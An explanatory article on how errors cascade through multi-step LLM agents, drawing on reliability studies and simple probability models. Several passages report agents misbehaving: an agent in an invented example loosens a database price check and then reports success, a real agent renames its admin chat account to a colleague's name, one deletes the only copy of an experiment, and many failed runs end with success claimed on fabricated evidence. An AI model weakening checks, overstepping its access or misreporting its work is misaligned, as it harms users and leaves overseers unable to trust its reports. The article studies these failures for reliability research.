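# Error cascades in AI agents: how linked errors are detected, graded and stopped

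## What is an error cascade in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, choosing an action, seeing the result, and then choosing again. An error cascade is a series of errors in which an early step gets something wrong and later steps go wrong because they use its output. Agents now work for tens or even hundreds of steps on code, databases and correspondence, often with little supervision, so a mistake near the start can spoil a lot of later work. Engineers have spent decades studying how errors spread through computer systems, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

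### How an agent works

The work has the form of a loop, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide into planning, acting and observing. The model plans how to make progress and writes a request for an action, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a message. It receives the outcome as new text, and the loop starts over. One pass through the loop is a step. A run is one complete execution of a task, from the first step to the last. (Words such as "plans" describe the text that the model produces; Reid and colleagues caution that they imply no human-like understanding, and the same goes for an agent that "assumes" or "ignores" something.)

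The model only produces text, and the harness, the software around the model, does everything else. It builds the model's input from the instructions, earlier steps and tool results, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and decides when to stop. Harnesses can also cause errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. They found that in 26 of them a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then returned a final answer that no agent had written.

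A log is the record of a run. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, treats a run as the complete sequence of tool calls, model responses and intermediate reasoning. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), another test of agents, each run produces an interaction log, metadata, an event trace and the evaluation output. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, converted 2,518 runs into one format with a thought, an action and an observation for every step. These runs averaged 28 steps on software repairs and 33 on tasks in a computer terminal, and the longest reached 200.

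A log shows what the model wrote, what the harness did with it and what came back. A reader has to work out whether each step was right, and outside a test there is usually no evaluation output to help.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems people can justifiably trust, separates three things that everyday speech runs together. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out the definitions:

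- A **failure** is an event: the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An **error** is a wrong state inside the system, one that may lead to a failure.
- A **fault** is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error.

For example, a worn memory cell in a bank's computer is a fault. The cell flips a digit in a stored balance, which is the error, and the bank prints a wrong statement, which is the failure. If the program overwrites the balance before anyone prints it, the error disappears and no failure follows. The definition of a fault is hedged because somebody has to decide how far back to look for a cause (the cell, the supplier who made it, or the engineer who skipped the test).

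Avižienis and colleagues write that an error within one component is "successively transformed into other errors" as the computation goes on. Once an error reaches the component's output, the component has failed, and that failure becomes an external fault for the next component.

Wang and colleagues apply the three terms to agents and point out a difference. Conventional software can run an integrity check to find out whether its stored data has changed by accident. That check is not enough for an agent, because a note can remain unchanged in storage and still be false. Whether the note is true depends on its meaning and its source. An agent's state includes its notes, plan and assumptions, all in plain text, where a false sentence can be as well-formed as a true one.

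Studies of agents usually attach errors to steps because logs record steps. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if the agent committed to something rather than just reading, the decision was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. They judge only the agent's thought and action, not the environment's response. This standard is stricter than the older, broader sense of a wrong state, which also includes tool calls that fail through no fault of the agent. Monitoring software has to handle those failures too.

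The terms for a cascade build on this:

- A **root error** is an error that no earlier error caused.
- An **inherited error** is an error that would not have occurred without an earlier one.
- An **error cascade**, or **chain**, is a root error together with all the errors inherited from it, directly or through other errors.
- **Chain length** is the number of errors in the cascade.

Chain length differs from the number of steps in the run because correct steps and unrelated errors can fall between the errors of a chain. A chain branches when two later steps both rely on the same wrong result. The first error in a run is always a root error, but later errors can be root errors too.

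Calling an error "inherited" means claiming that an earlier mistake caused it, and a log alone is not enough to establish that. Rahman and colleagues had a language model sort the mistakes in their runs into root errors and consequences of earlier mistakes. When a second model did the same, the two agreed with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The distinction is workable, but two judges will sometimes classify the same error differently, so researchers have looked for firmer tests of whether errors are linked.

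A visible error produces a signal that a program can read, such as a failed tool call or an exception, while a silent error produces none. (Avižienis and colleagues call these "detected" and "latent" errors, and keep "silent failure" for a system that stops delivering anything.) *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly separates syntactic failures, which break a format and often come to light in parsing or validation, from semantic ones, whose output has valid structure but wrong content. A traditional program throws an exception where it fails, but an agent can carry on, and according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) a wrong decision at step 7 may surface only when a test suite fails much later.

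### An example: the price file

In this invented example, a shop asks an agent to import a supplier's new price file into its database and email customers about changed prices. The file lists a kettle at 1999, and the supplier explains in a note that all amounts are in cents. The kettle therefore costs $19.99, the price the shop already charges.

| Step | What happens | Signal a program can read | Place in the chain |
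|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the task and lists the files | None | Correct step |
| 2 | It opens the price file and the supplier's note | None | Correct step |
| 3 | It takes the amounts to be dollars | None | Root error |
| 4 | It writes a conversion script on that basis | None | Inherited |
| 5 | It tries a test import, and the database's price check rejects the new prices | Rejection | Inherited |
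| 6 | It retries the same import, with the same result | Rejection | Inherited |
| 7 | It loosens the price check | None | Inherited |
| 8 | It imports the prices into the live database | None | Inherited |
| 9 | It emails 400 customers about the changes | None | Inherited |
| 10 | It displays the kettle's old price, $19.99, beside the new one, $1,999.00, and ignores the difference | None | Inherited |
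| 11 | Its upload of an optional report times out, because the file server is overloaded | Timeout | Unrelated |
| 12 | It reports success | None | Inherited |

The run has twelve steps, and the chain has a length of nine (steps 3 to 10 and step 12). Three errors are visible, at steps 5, 6 and 11, but only the rejections at steps 5 and 6 belong to the chain. The timeout at step 11 would have happened whatever the kettle cost. An operator who saw only these three errors in the log might well start with the file server, since its error came last.

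In dependable computing terms, the error is the assumption about dollars, which leads to a wrong script, a weakened check and wrong rows in the database. The failure comes at step 8, when the shop starts offering kettles at $1,999. The fault is debatable. It could be the model passing over the note, or the supplier putting the unit in a separate document.

Steps 4, 7, 8 and 9 contain state-changing actions, which alter something outside the agent. Here they alter a script, a rule, a database and 400 inboxes. The shop can restore the database from a backup but cannot unsend the emails.

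An early error does not make later ones inevitable. The price check at step 5 worked, and if the agent had then gone back to the supplier's note, the chain would have ended at a length of three, with no harm done. Solving the task despite an earlier mistake is called recovery. Some studies leave out such episodes. *Aegis* (2025), which traces failed runs back to their first unsuccessful subtask, does not count slips that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome, such as a mistyped command. This makes sense for explaining failures, but such counts cannot show how many chains stop early.

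In step 10, the agent passes over evidence that is on the screen, which seems to be common. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and reported that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

They also retell a real log with the same pattern. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. It renamed the account and messaged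 the wrong colleague, which led to the waiting.

### What is not a cascade

A single large error can do more harm than a long chain of errors. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so that one decision destroyed weeks of computation without any further errors. The run still passed its test. Severity, meaning how much harm errors have done or are likely to do, is therefore distinct from chain length, even if the two often rise together.

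Retry loops are more easily confused with cascades, because they also fill a log with related errors. In a loop the agent repeats an action and gets the same result, while in a cascade one error leads to a different kind of error, as when a wrong assumption causes an error in a script, which then causes one in a database. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists the "step loop" as a separate failure type and defines it as repeating earlier steps without justification. A loop can also start without an earlier error. One practitioner quoted in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* had seen agents that had already solved the task keep calling outside services "until they hit rate limits".

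But a loop can also sit inside a cascade, as the retry at step 6 does, and then it distorts the count. If every turn of waiting in the Alex Turner run is an error, the chain is more than 80 errors long, though hardly anything new went wrong after the message. The price file chain has a length of nine if each wrong step is counted once, including the retry, and eight if identical repeats are merged. Either convention is defensible, but figures for chain length mean little without knowing which one the author used.

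In an outage, the errors share a cause but do not cause one another. Suppose the file server had gone down completely at step 2, so that every later upload and download failed. The log would contain a burst of errors, but the second upload would have failed even if the first had succeeded. Avižienis and colleagues call the simplest version of this "multiple related errors" and give the example of a burst of electromagnetic radiation that upsets several components at once. Restoring the server and repeating the failed calls would fix the outage, whereas in the price-file run the agent repeated the failed call at step 6 without success.

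Errors can also occur in the same run without being linked. A long run gives unrelated things more time to go wrong, and the timeout at step 11 is one example. Similarity is not a reliable sign of a link. Avižienis and colleagues note that independent faults can produce similar errors and that related faults can produce distinct ones. The rejection at step 5 and the timeout at step 11 are both failed tool calls, so a simple error counter treats them alike, while the rejection and the 400 emails look nothing alike but have the same root cause. Clustering doesn't prove a link either, although a wrong step does make another one more likely.

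### "Cascading failures" in security

Security specialists use a similar phrase in a somewhat different sense. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications, drawing on more than 100 researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). The eighth entry, ASI08, is "Cascading Failures". *Agentic Security*, a presentation by one of the list's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026), defines it as a single fault or malicious event that "propagates across interlinked agents". In its example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert, follow their automated playbooks, and shut down services needlessly.

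ASI08 emphasizes how a defect spreads between agents and systems. Snyk's developer course *Cascading Failures* explains that the defect's origin does not set ASI08 apart, and that a problem confined to a single compromised agent typically belongs under another entry. The course's main scenario, also invented, starts with a units mistake much like the one in the price file. A faulty data source makes busy servers look almost idle. A planning agent recommends cutting capacity, a deployment agent cuts it, a security agent finds no rule against the cut, and a monitoring agent interprets the drop in alerts as a good sign.

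The price-file agent goes through a similar sequence alone. Its errors pass from one step to the next within a single run, which is closer to what Avižienis and colleagues describe as propagation inside a component than between components. The distinction is not strict, since Snyk also counts spread across sessions, where an agent stores a false conclusion and reuses it later. A chain can also spread beyond the run where it began. If a second agent set the shop's advertising budget from the live database, the kettle's $1,999 price would affect that agent's work too, and ASI08 would apply.

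## How does one error lead to the next?

A language model has no memory of its own between steps, so it works only from the input that the harness builds and what its tools return. An early error can therefore affect a later step only if something has preserved it, such as a sentence in the history, a file, a plan or a message to another agent. In the price-file run, the assumption about dollars stayed in the agent's history, the conversion script carried it into the database, and the emails carried it to 400 customers.

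### How errors persist

One error leads to the next most directly when a false belief stays in the agent's context, the text that the model receives at each step. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. In one run, an agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. No error message appeared until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

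An agent can also form a false belief when it can see the relevant evidence. In another run, the terminal showed an error because it could not find "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder the task required, so it built a copy elsewhere. The copy was in the administrator's home folder, which suggests that the agent already had the necessary rights.

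Zhao and colleagues looked for the error that determined the outcome of each failed run. False premises like these two were the most common cause, at 30.7%. In 57.9% of all cases, including those with false premises, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%.

Sometimes the agent makes up the belief. Wang and colleagues traced 26% of their 95 failed runs to a fact, lookup result or check that the agent had invented, or to a placeholder it had passed to a tool as if it were real. One placeholder was the file path "path_to_local_copy". The tools then reported success, so the invention looked like a confirmed result. If an agent writes an invented fact to long-term memory, the fact can persist after the run ends.

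A wrong plan persists in much the same way, except that the later steps can be correct on their own. An agent that has decided to repair the wrong part of a program may edit that part cleanly and test it thoroughly. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in a plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so restoring an earlier state would only have repeated it.

Reasoning and planning errors also start more chains than faulty actions, such as invalid commands, even though faulty actions are more common overall. Rahman and colleagues had a language model classify the mistakes in their runs. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Someone reading a log from the end will therefore find more faulty actions than reasoning or planning errors.

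Files and databases can preserve an error too, and an agent that reads a damaged table usually gets no warning. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Obada Kraishan in which tools returned deliberately faulty results. Agents pointed out the fault in 91% of trials when the tool reported an error outright, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The 95 natural runs provide little evidence about what happens when an agent corrupts a live database, because they took place in isolated test environments and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system.

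Errors can also spread less visibly through summaries. When a run grows long, the harness may shorten the history by having a model summarize it. The summary might record a rejected import as "import attempted", leaving no sign of the error for the next step. Wang and colleagues warn about a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified". It is unclear how often this happens. Rahman and colleagues included a category for summaries that drop necessary details, and their judge found no case among 6,967 mistakes. But the runs averaged only about 30 steps, which may have left little to summarize, and two judges agreed poorly on such fine categories (a kappa of 0.30).

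An error can also pass to another agent, which often receives the result but not the work behind it. In 10 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that produced the answer never received the real question. Across all the runs, the wrong information was reused a median of five times between its origin and the failure. Typically, one agent produced the wrong information and sent it in a message to another agent, which acted on it.

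A team's layout seems to strongly affect how well it withstands errors. In an experiment summarized by Wang and colleagues, Jinhao Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure still solved 53% of their tasks, while teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy solved about 3%. In the flat teams, the correct information could still arrive by another path.

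The run with the renamed chat account combines several of these routes. The agent first made a bad decision by renaming itself when it could have searched the company directory for Alex Turner. It then messaged the wrong colleague, and the belief that it had asked Alex stayed in its context for all 81 turns of waiting. It received two observations that contained evidence of the mistake but acted on neither. The run ended after 22 minutes with no repository copied and the account still renamed.

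Many false statements cause no further errors, though. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited six agents that search the web and write reports, using 100 questions chosen because they tended to produce false claims. Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims had no support in the sources they had retrieved. Yet in the five systems where the researchers could check planned actions, such as new searches, only 0.2% to 1.8% of those actions built on an earlier false claim. This measure leaves out false claims that went straight into the final report, so it understates how much errors spread, but it suggests that the next search often doesn't depend on the last false claim.

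### Self-conditioning

In all these routes, a later step uses the content of an earlier error. A model can also err more often just because its input contains its own earlier errors, even if it doesn't need to use them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its input, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

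The test used a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain the errors. Each model was given a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

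Even a model with a small, constant error rate will eventually make mistakes in a long task. But here the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. The growing length of the input or the errors in it could have caused this decline, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Any decline with a fully correct history had to come from length. When they raised the share of wrong answers but kept the length the same, any further decline had to come from the errors.

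Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a clean history, and it dropped further as the share of errors in the history rose. The decline came from new mistakes rather than one mistake carried forward, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the total should have been 40 but the model had 50, and the next number was 7, an answer of 57 counted as correct.

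Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

Training models to write out their reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models trained this way kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the training rewarded correct answers rather than likely continuations, and the setup removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, so the model approached each turn afresh. The reasoning they read did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their totals did not remove it either, because rechecking took up a lot of context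 and introduced new arithmetic errors.

Deleting old turns from the context helped, but this task is unusually well suited to deletion because only the latest total matters. An agent that lost the supplier's note about cents this way would do worse.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to newer models. The models in the study date from 2025, and the finding about reasoning comes from one model family. Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 only on how many additions each could complete in one turn, which involves no history of errors. They present their results as observations about current models, not as permanent properties of the technology.

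The evidence for self-conditioning in real agent work is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed existing annotations of failed runs and estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but a retry loop or a persistent false belief would also produce this pattern, so the percentages are best read as rough upper estimates. The controlled experiment is still good evidence that the effect exists.

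Self-conditioning makes a chain of errors hard to reconstruct because the later error may share no content with the earlier ones, leaving nothing in the log to connect them. Eliminating self-conditioning would not stop errors from spreading in other ways. For example, a model that reasons carefully from a wrong price in a database will still arrive at a wrong price.

### What happens after the first mistake

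Whether a first mistake ruins a run depends on what the agent does next and how its environment responds. The broadest figures on this come from the 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues collected: 1,851 in a computer terminal (which they call "computer use"), 565 software repairs and 102 data analyses in biology. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. A language model then judged from the later steps whether the agent had noticed the mistake and whether it had kept going regardless.

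About 1,120 runs contained an identifiable first mistake. Of these:

- 69.5% never solved the task.
- 38.5% showed no sign that the agent had noticed the mistake.
- 72.6% kept going, with the agent taking new actions or declaring the task finished without correcting the mistake.
- 13.7% met all three conditions.

The last figure is surprisingly low, since about 19% of the runs would meet all three conditions if the conditions were independent. A likely reason is that failing to notice was common in different kinds of work than failing to recover.

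In software engineering, agents missed the mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. A software agent that makes a bad edit runs the tests, sees one fail, and changes the code until it passes. It can do this without writing that its first edit was wrong. Many terminal tasks have no comparable test, so an agent may report that something is wrong but have no way to confirm a repair.

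Noticing a mistake made almost no difference by itself to whether agents recovered. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed the mistake, and computer-use agents recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not. Most of the noticing happened in computer use, where recovery was rare either way, so pooling the domains makes agents that noticed their mistakes appear to do worse. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

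The feedback explanation is plausible, but these data can't confirm it because the researchers did not vary the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. Software repairs may differ from terminal tasks in other ways, such as difficulty. The researchers describe the recovery figures and the comparison between domains as "directional". In the biology runs, agents often missed mistakes and also failed to recover, but there were too few runs to conclude much.

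In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single early mistake that marked a turning point, and the failure built up gradually. The figures above leave those runs out.

### Evidence that goes unused

Wang and colleagues worked backward from runs that had already failed, asking where the error had entered and whether anything in the run had contradicted it. In most of the runs, a team of agents was answering research questions. Anthropic's language model Claude annotated the runs by following a written protocol, and the researchers report no check of its agreement with human annotators on the same annotation questions.

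For 88 of the runs, people had previously marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which allows a partial check. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Earlier choices are expected because Claude was looking for the point where the wrong belief first entered, often in a plan that the marked step carried out. In those 88 runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through.

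In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the failure. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs. In 41 runs it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Together, these 60 runs make up 88% of the 68. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

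The 88% comes from a sample of only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents ignore evidence in general. A run in which an agent used the evidence well would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

Zhao and colleagues included successful runs, which gives a fairer comparison. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, and in only 37% of failed runs before those runs became unrecoverable. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since if a run contains a serious error and still succeeds, the agent must have dealt with the error somehow. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one mistake.

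This is consistent with the finding that noticing makes no difference, because Rahman and colleagues looked for an acknowledgement in the agent's reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues looked for a response to a signal. An agent can write that something has gone wrong and then continue unchanged, as the checking agent did with the gyms.

### The gap between error and symptom

In all three studies errors tend to start early, but the researchers used different definitions of the start and of the symptom.

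| | Rahman and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,518, successful and failed | 95 failed | 1,794, of which 1,184 failed |
| Starting point | First mistake | Earliest error that led to the failure | Error that decided the failure |
| Who marked it | Two people, with a third for disagreements | Claude | Claude drafted, two people decided |
| Median position | Step 7 in terminal tasks, step 14 in software repairs (failed runs in the published benchmark) | 18% of the way through | Step 7, in failed runs with a median of 27 steps |
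| Symptom | About 84% of failed runs in these two domains ended on a step that looked correct | The failure came a further 67% of the run later | First visible sign at about step 16 |

Rahman et al. and Zhao et al. both used public runs from the same terminal benchmark, with many of the same models. Some runs may appear in both studies, so their agreement on step 7 is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were separate.

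The gaps are not directly comparable either. Wang and colleagues treat the wrong final answer as the symptom, or the end of the run if there was no answer, and both come late. Zhao and colleagues count the first observable sign of the error, and their median covers only the runs that showed one. Their gap of roughly ten steps is therefore the better guide to how long an operator might wait for a signal. The wait may also depend on the kind of error. In the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the median delay before the failure was 8.5 steps after a misread observation and five after an invented fact, though only ten runs began with a misreading.

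Zhao and colleagues also marked the step in each failed run after which they saw no further successful correction. The median was around step 12, so in a typical run the last chance of recovery had passed before the first visible sign. In 39% of failed runs the decisive error left no room for recovery, and the median window for recovery was a single step. However, 239 runs could still be corrected more than ten steps after the error. Because this point is only known in hindsight, it shows that the agent did not recover, not that recovery was impossible.

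Once that point had passed, only 18% of the agents stopped quickly. In 28% of failed runs, the agent mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome, and in 15% it repeated an approach that had already failed. In another 24%, the agent tried to fix the wrong problem, though each repair could look sensible on its own. These attempts took a median of 21 more steps and accounted for 39% of all the wasted work.

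In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so it was far more often a late error in the cascade than the one that started it.

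## How much does one error raise the chance of another?

The simplest way to estimate how errors add up is to assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. If every step succeeds with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability p^n. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would complete ten steps without an error about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and fifty steps about 8% of the time.

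The formula p^n assumes that steps are independent, so an error at step 3 doesn't change the chance of an error at step 4. Using p^n as the chance of solving the task also assumes that the agent can't repair an error. Neither assumption holds for agents. A false belief can spoil several later steps, and in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task about 30% of the time after a first mistake.

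Because agents can repair errors, p^n underestimates how often they succeed. Less obviously, dependence between errors changes how they are spread across runs. Suppose that 100 runs contain 100 errors. If the errors fall at random, about 37 runs will have none. If they fall at random in groups of five, about 82 runs will have none, but the other 18 or so will average more than five errors each. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to a typical run unless one also knows how strongly errors cluster.

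### Success and task length

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to working time, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had tested agents on software and research tasks and recorded how long each task took human experts. Ord showed that a very simple model fitted the results well: the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, which Ord called the agent's half-life:

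success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to be limited to tasks of less than a minute.

Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the task. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of tasks. Even a perfect fit would not show whether errors cause one another, because the hazard describes only when the fatal error happens, not how many errors follow it.

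Success falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, because the hard ones fail early and the easier ones remain. It falls faster if problems build up during a task.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, found signs of a faster fall. Their test suite, HORIZON, has more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened the tasks in stages, either by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining separate tasks into one. Each set of longer tasks contained the shorter ones, to keep the type of work the same. The published curves cover GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, with three runs at each length.

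Success generally held steady or declined slowly over the first few subtasks, then dropped sharply. With a constant failure rate, the largest losses would instead come at the start. If agents had an 80% chance of success on each subtask, for example, overall success would fall from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%. The drop came after very few subtasks for agents on websites, and later for operating-system and database tasks. The simulated robot's success fell steeply when even a few subtasks were added, which is harder to distinguish from a constant but high failure rate.

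HORIZON therefore casts doubt on a constant chance of failure per subtask, at least for operating systems and databases, but it doesn't show that early errors caused the drop. A longer task gives the agent more instructions to remember and more text to search, and joined tasks need coordination. Wang, Bai and colleagues had a language model classify the failures, and it attributed a substantial share to planning errors, memory limits and forgotten constraints. An agent can forget a constraint in a long task without having made an earlier error.

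### The worst case

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's decisions, gave an early answer to how much more damage errors can do when one makes another more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, considers a learner that errs at a small rate e in situations the expert would normally encounter. A typical case is a self-driving car trained on a good driver's steering. The good driver rarely drifts toward the edge of the road, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover. Once the car drifts, it may keep steering wrongly.

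In the worst case, the learner gets every remaining step wrong after its first error. Over T steps, an error at step 1 then costs T steps, an error at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. Multiplying each cost by the chance of an error and adding them up gives:

e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2

The total number of wrong steps therefore grows with the error rate times the square of the run's length, or "order eT²". With an error rate of 1%, this total comes to 2.1 in a 20-step run, compared with 0.2 if errors were independent. In a 100-step run it comes to about 50, compared with one.

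This is an upper limit for a learner that cannot return to familiar situations after an error. If a learner returns within a few steps, its total error grows only in proportion to T. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described DAgger, a training method that aims for this slower growth by having the expert label the situations the learner gets into. Language-model agents also learn in other ways, and they receive error messages and test results as they work, but how long they stay wrong after an error matters for them too.

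### A two-state model

In Rahman and colleagues' software and terminal runs, every step was labeled correct or wrong, so they could count how often a wrong step followed each kind. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These rates are enough to build a two-state model, in which the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was correct. That chance is *a* after a correct step and *b* after a wrong one.

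| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Overall share of wrong steps, a/(1 − b + a) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average streak of wrong steps, 1/(1 − b) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance that a streak reaches three, b² | 16% | 34% |
| Chance of two wrong steps in a row if errors were independent | 0.2% | 1.3% |

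The first two rows are measurements, and the others are calculated from them. A streak begins with one wrong step and continues with probability b each time, so its average length is 1 + b + b² + …, which equals 1/(1 − b). A streak reaches three steps if the two steps after the first are also wrong, which has probability b × b. The overall share of wrong steps can be calculated because, over a long run, streaks must start as often as they end. Squaring that share gives the last row, the chance that the two steps after an error would also be wrong if errors were independent.

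Most error streaks are short. About 60% of them end after a single wrong step in software engineering, and about 42% do in computer use. But streaks of three are roughly 70 times as common in software engineering, and 27 times as common in computer use, as they would be if errors were independent. In the model, only 0.03% of streaks in software engineering and 0.8% in computer use would reach ten steps.

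In this model, the chance of completing a run without any error is still p^n, provided that p is the success rate after a correct step. For a software run of 28 steps, the average length in the data, this gives 0.97^28, or about 43%. Using the overall success rate of 95.2% gives only 25%. For a terminal run of 33 steps, the two rates give 17% and 2%. Applying the formula to the average error rate from a set of logs therefore predicts far too few error-free runs.

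Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, found similar clustering in a different setting. They tested agents in several environments, including a simulated online shop where agents handle customer requests. They compared the state of the world implied by an agent's log with the true state recorded by the test environment, and looked for bursts of consecutive steps in which the two differed substantially. A model with independent errors at the same average rate reproduced the amount of error but not the clustering, and produced too few large bursts, while a two-state model captured more of the pattern.

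### Does one error cause the next?

In the data of Rahman and colleagues, a step is 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that one error causes the next.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that errors cluster in difficult work. Suppose that 19% of terminal work is hard, that the agent gets 58.1% of the steps in it wrong regardless of what it did before, and that it makes no errors in the rest. Then 58.1% of steps after a wrong step would be wrong, compared with 5.3% after a correct one. These are the same rates as in the real data, even though no error causes another. The same assumption reproduces the software engineering rates if 12% of the work is hard and the agent gets 40.4% of the steps in it wrong. The two rates alone cannot distinguish this situation from one in which each error in a streak causes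 the next.

Difficulty seems to play a part. Annotators found no identifiable first mistake in more than half of all the runs, whereas the two-state model predicts that only about 23% of the software and terminal runs would contain no wrong step if all runs had average length. Differences in length explain some of the gap, and some runs failed gradually without a step that annotators would mark as wrong. But errors also seem more concentrated in certain runs than the model predicts, as they would be if some tasks were much harder than others or some agents much weaker.

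Song and Cai tested whether early signs of trouble in a run of the simulated shop could predict later errors. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the early signs scored 0.616. The difficulty of the task predicted later errors about as well, and adding the early signs to it improved the prediction only slightly. But when Song and Cai put agents under artificial stress in a puzzle, the amount of added stress predicted collapse with a score of 0.979. So pressure can cause errors when it is strong enough, but the trouble that arises naturally in a run may mostly reflect a hard task.

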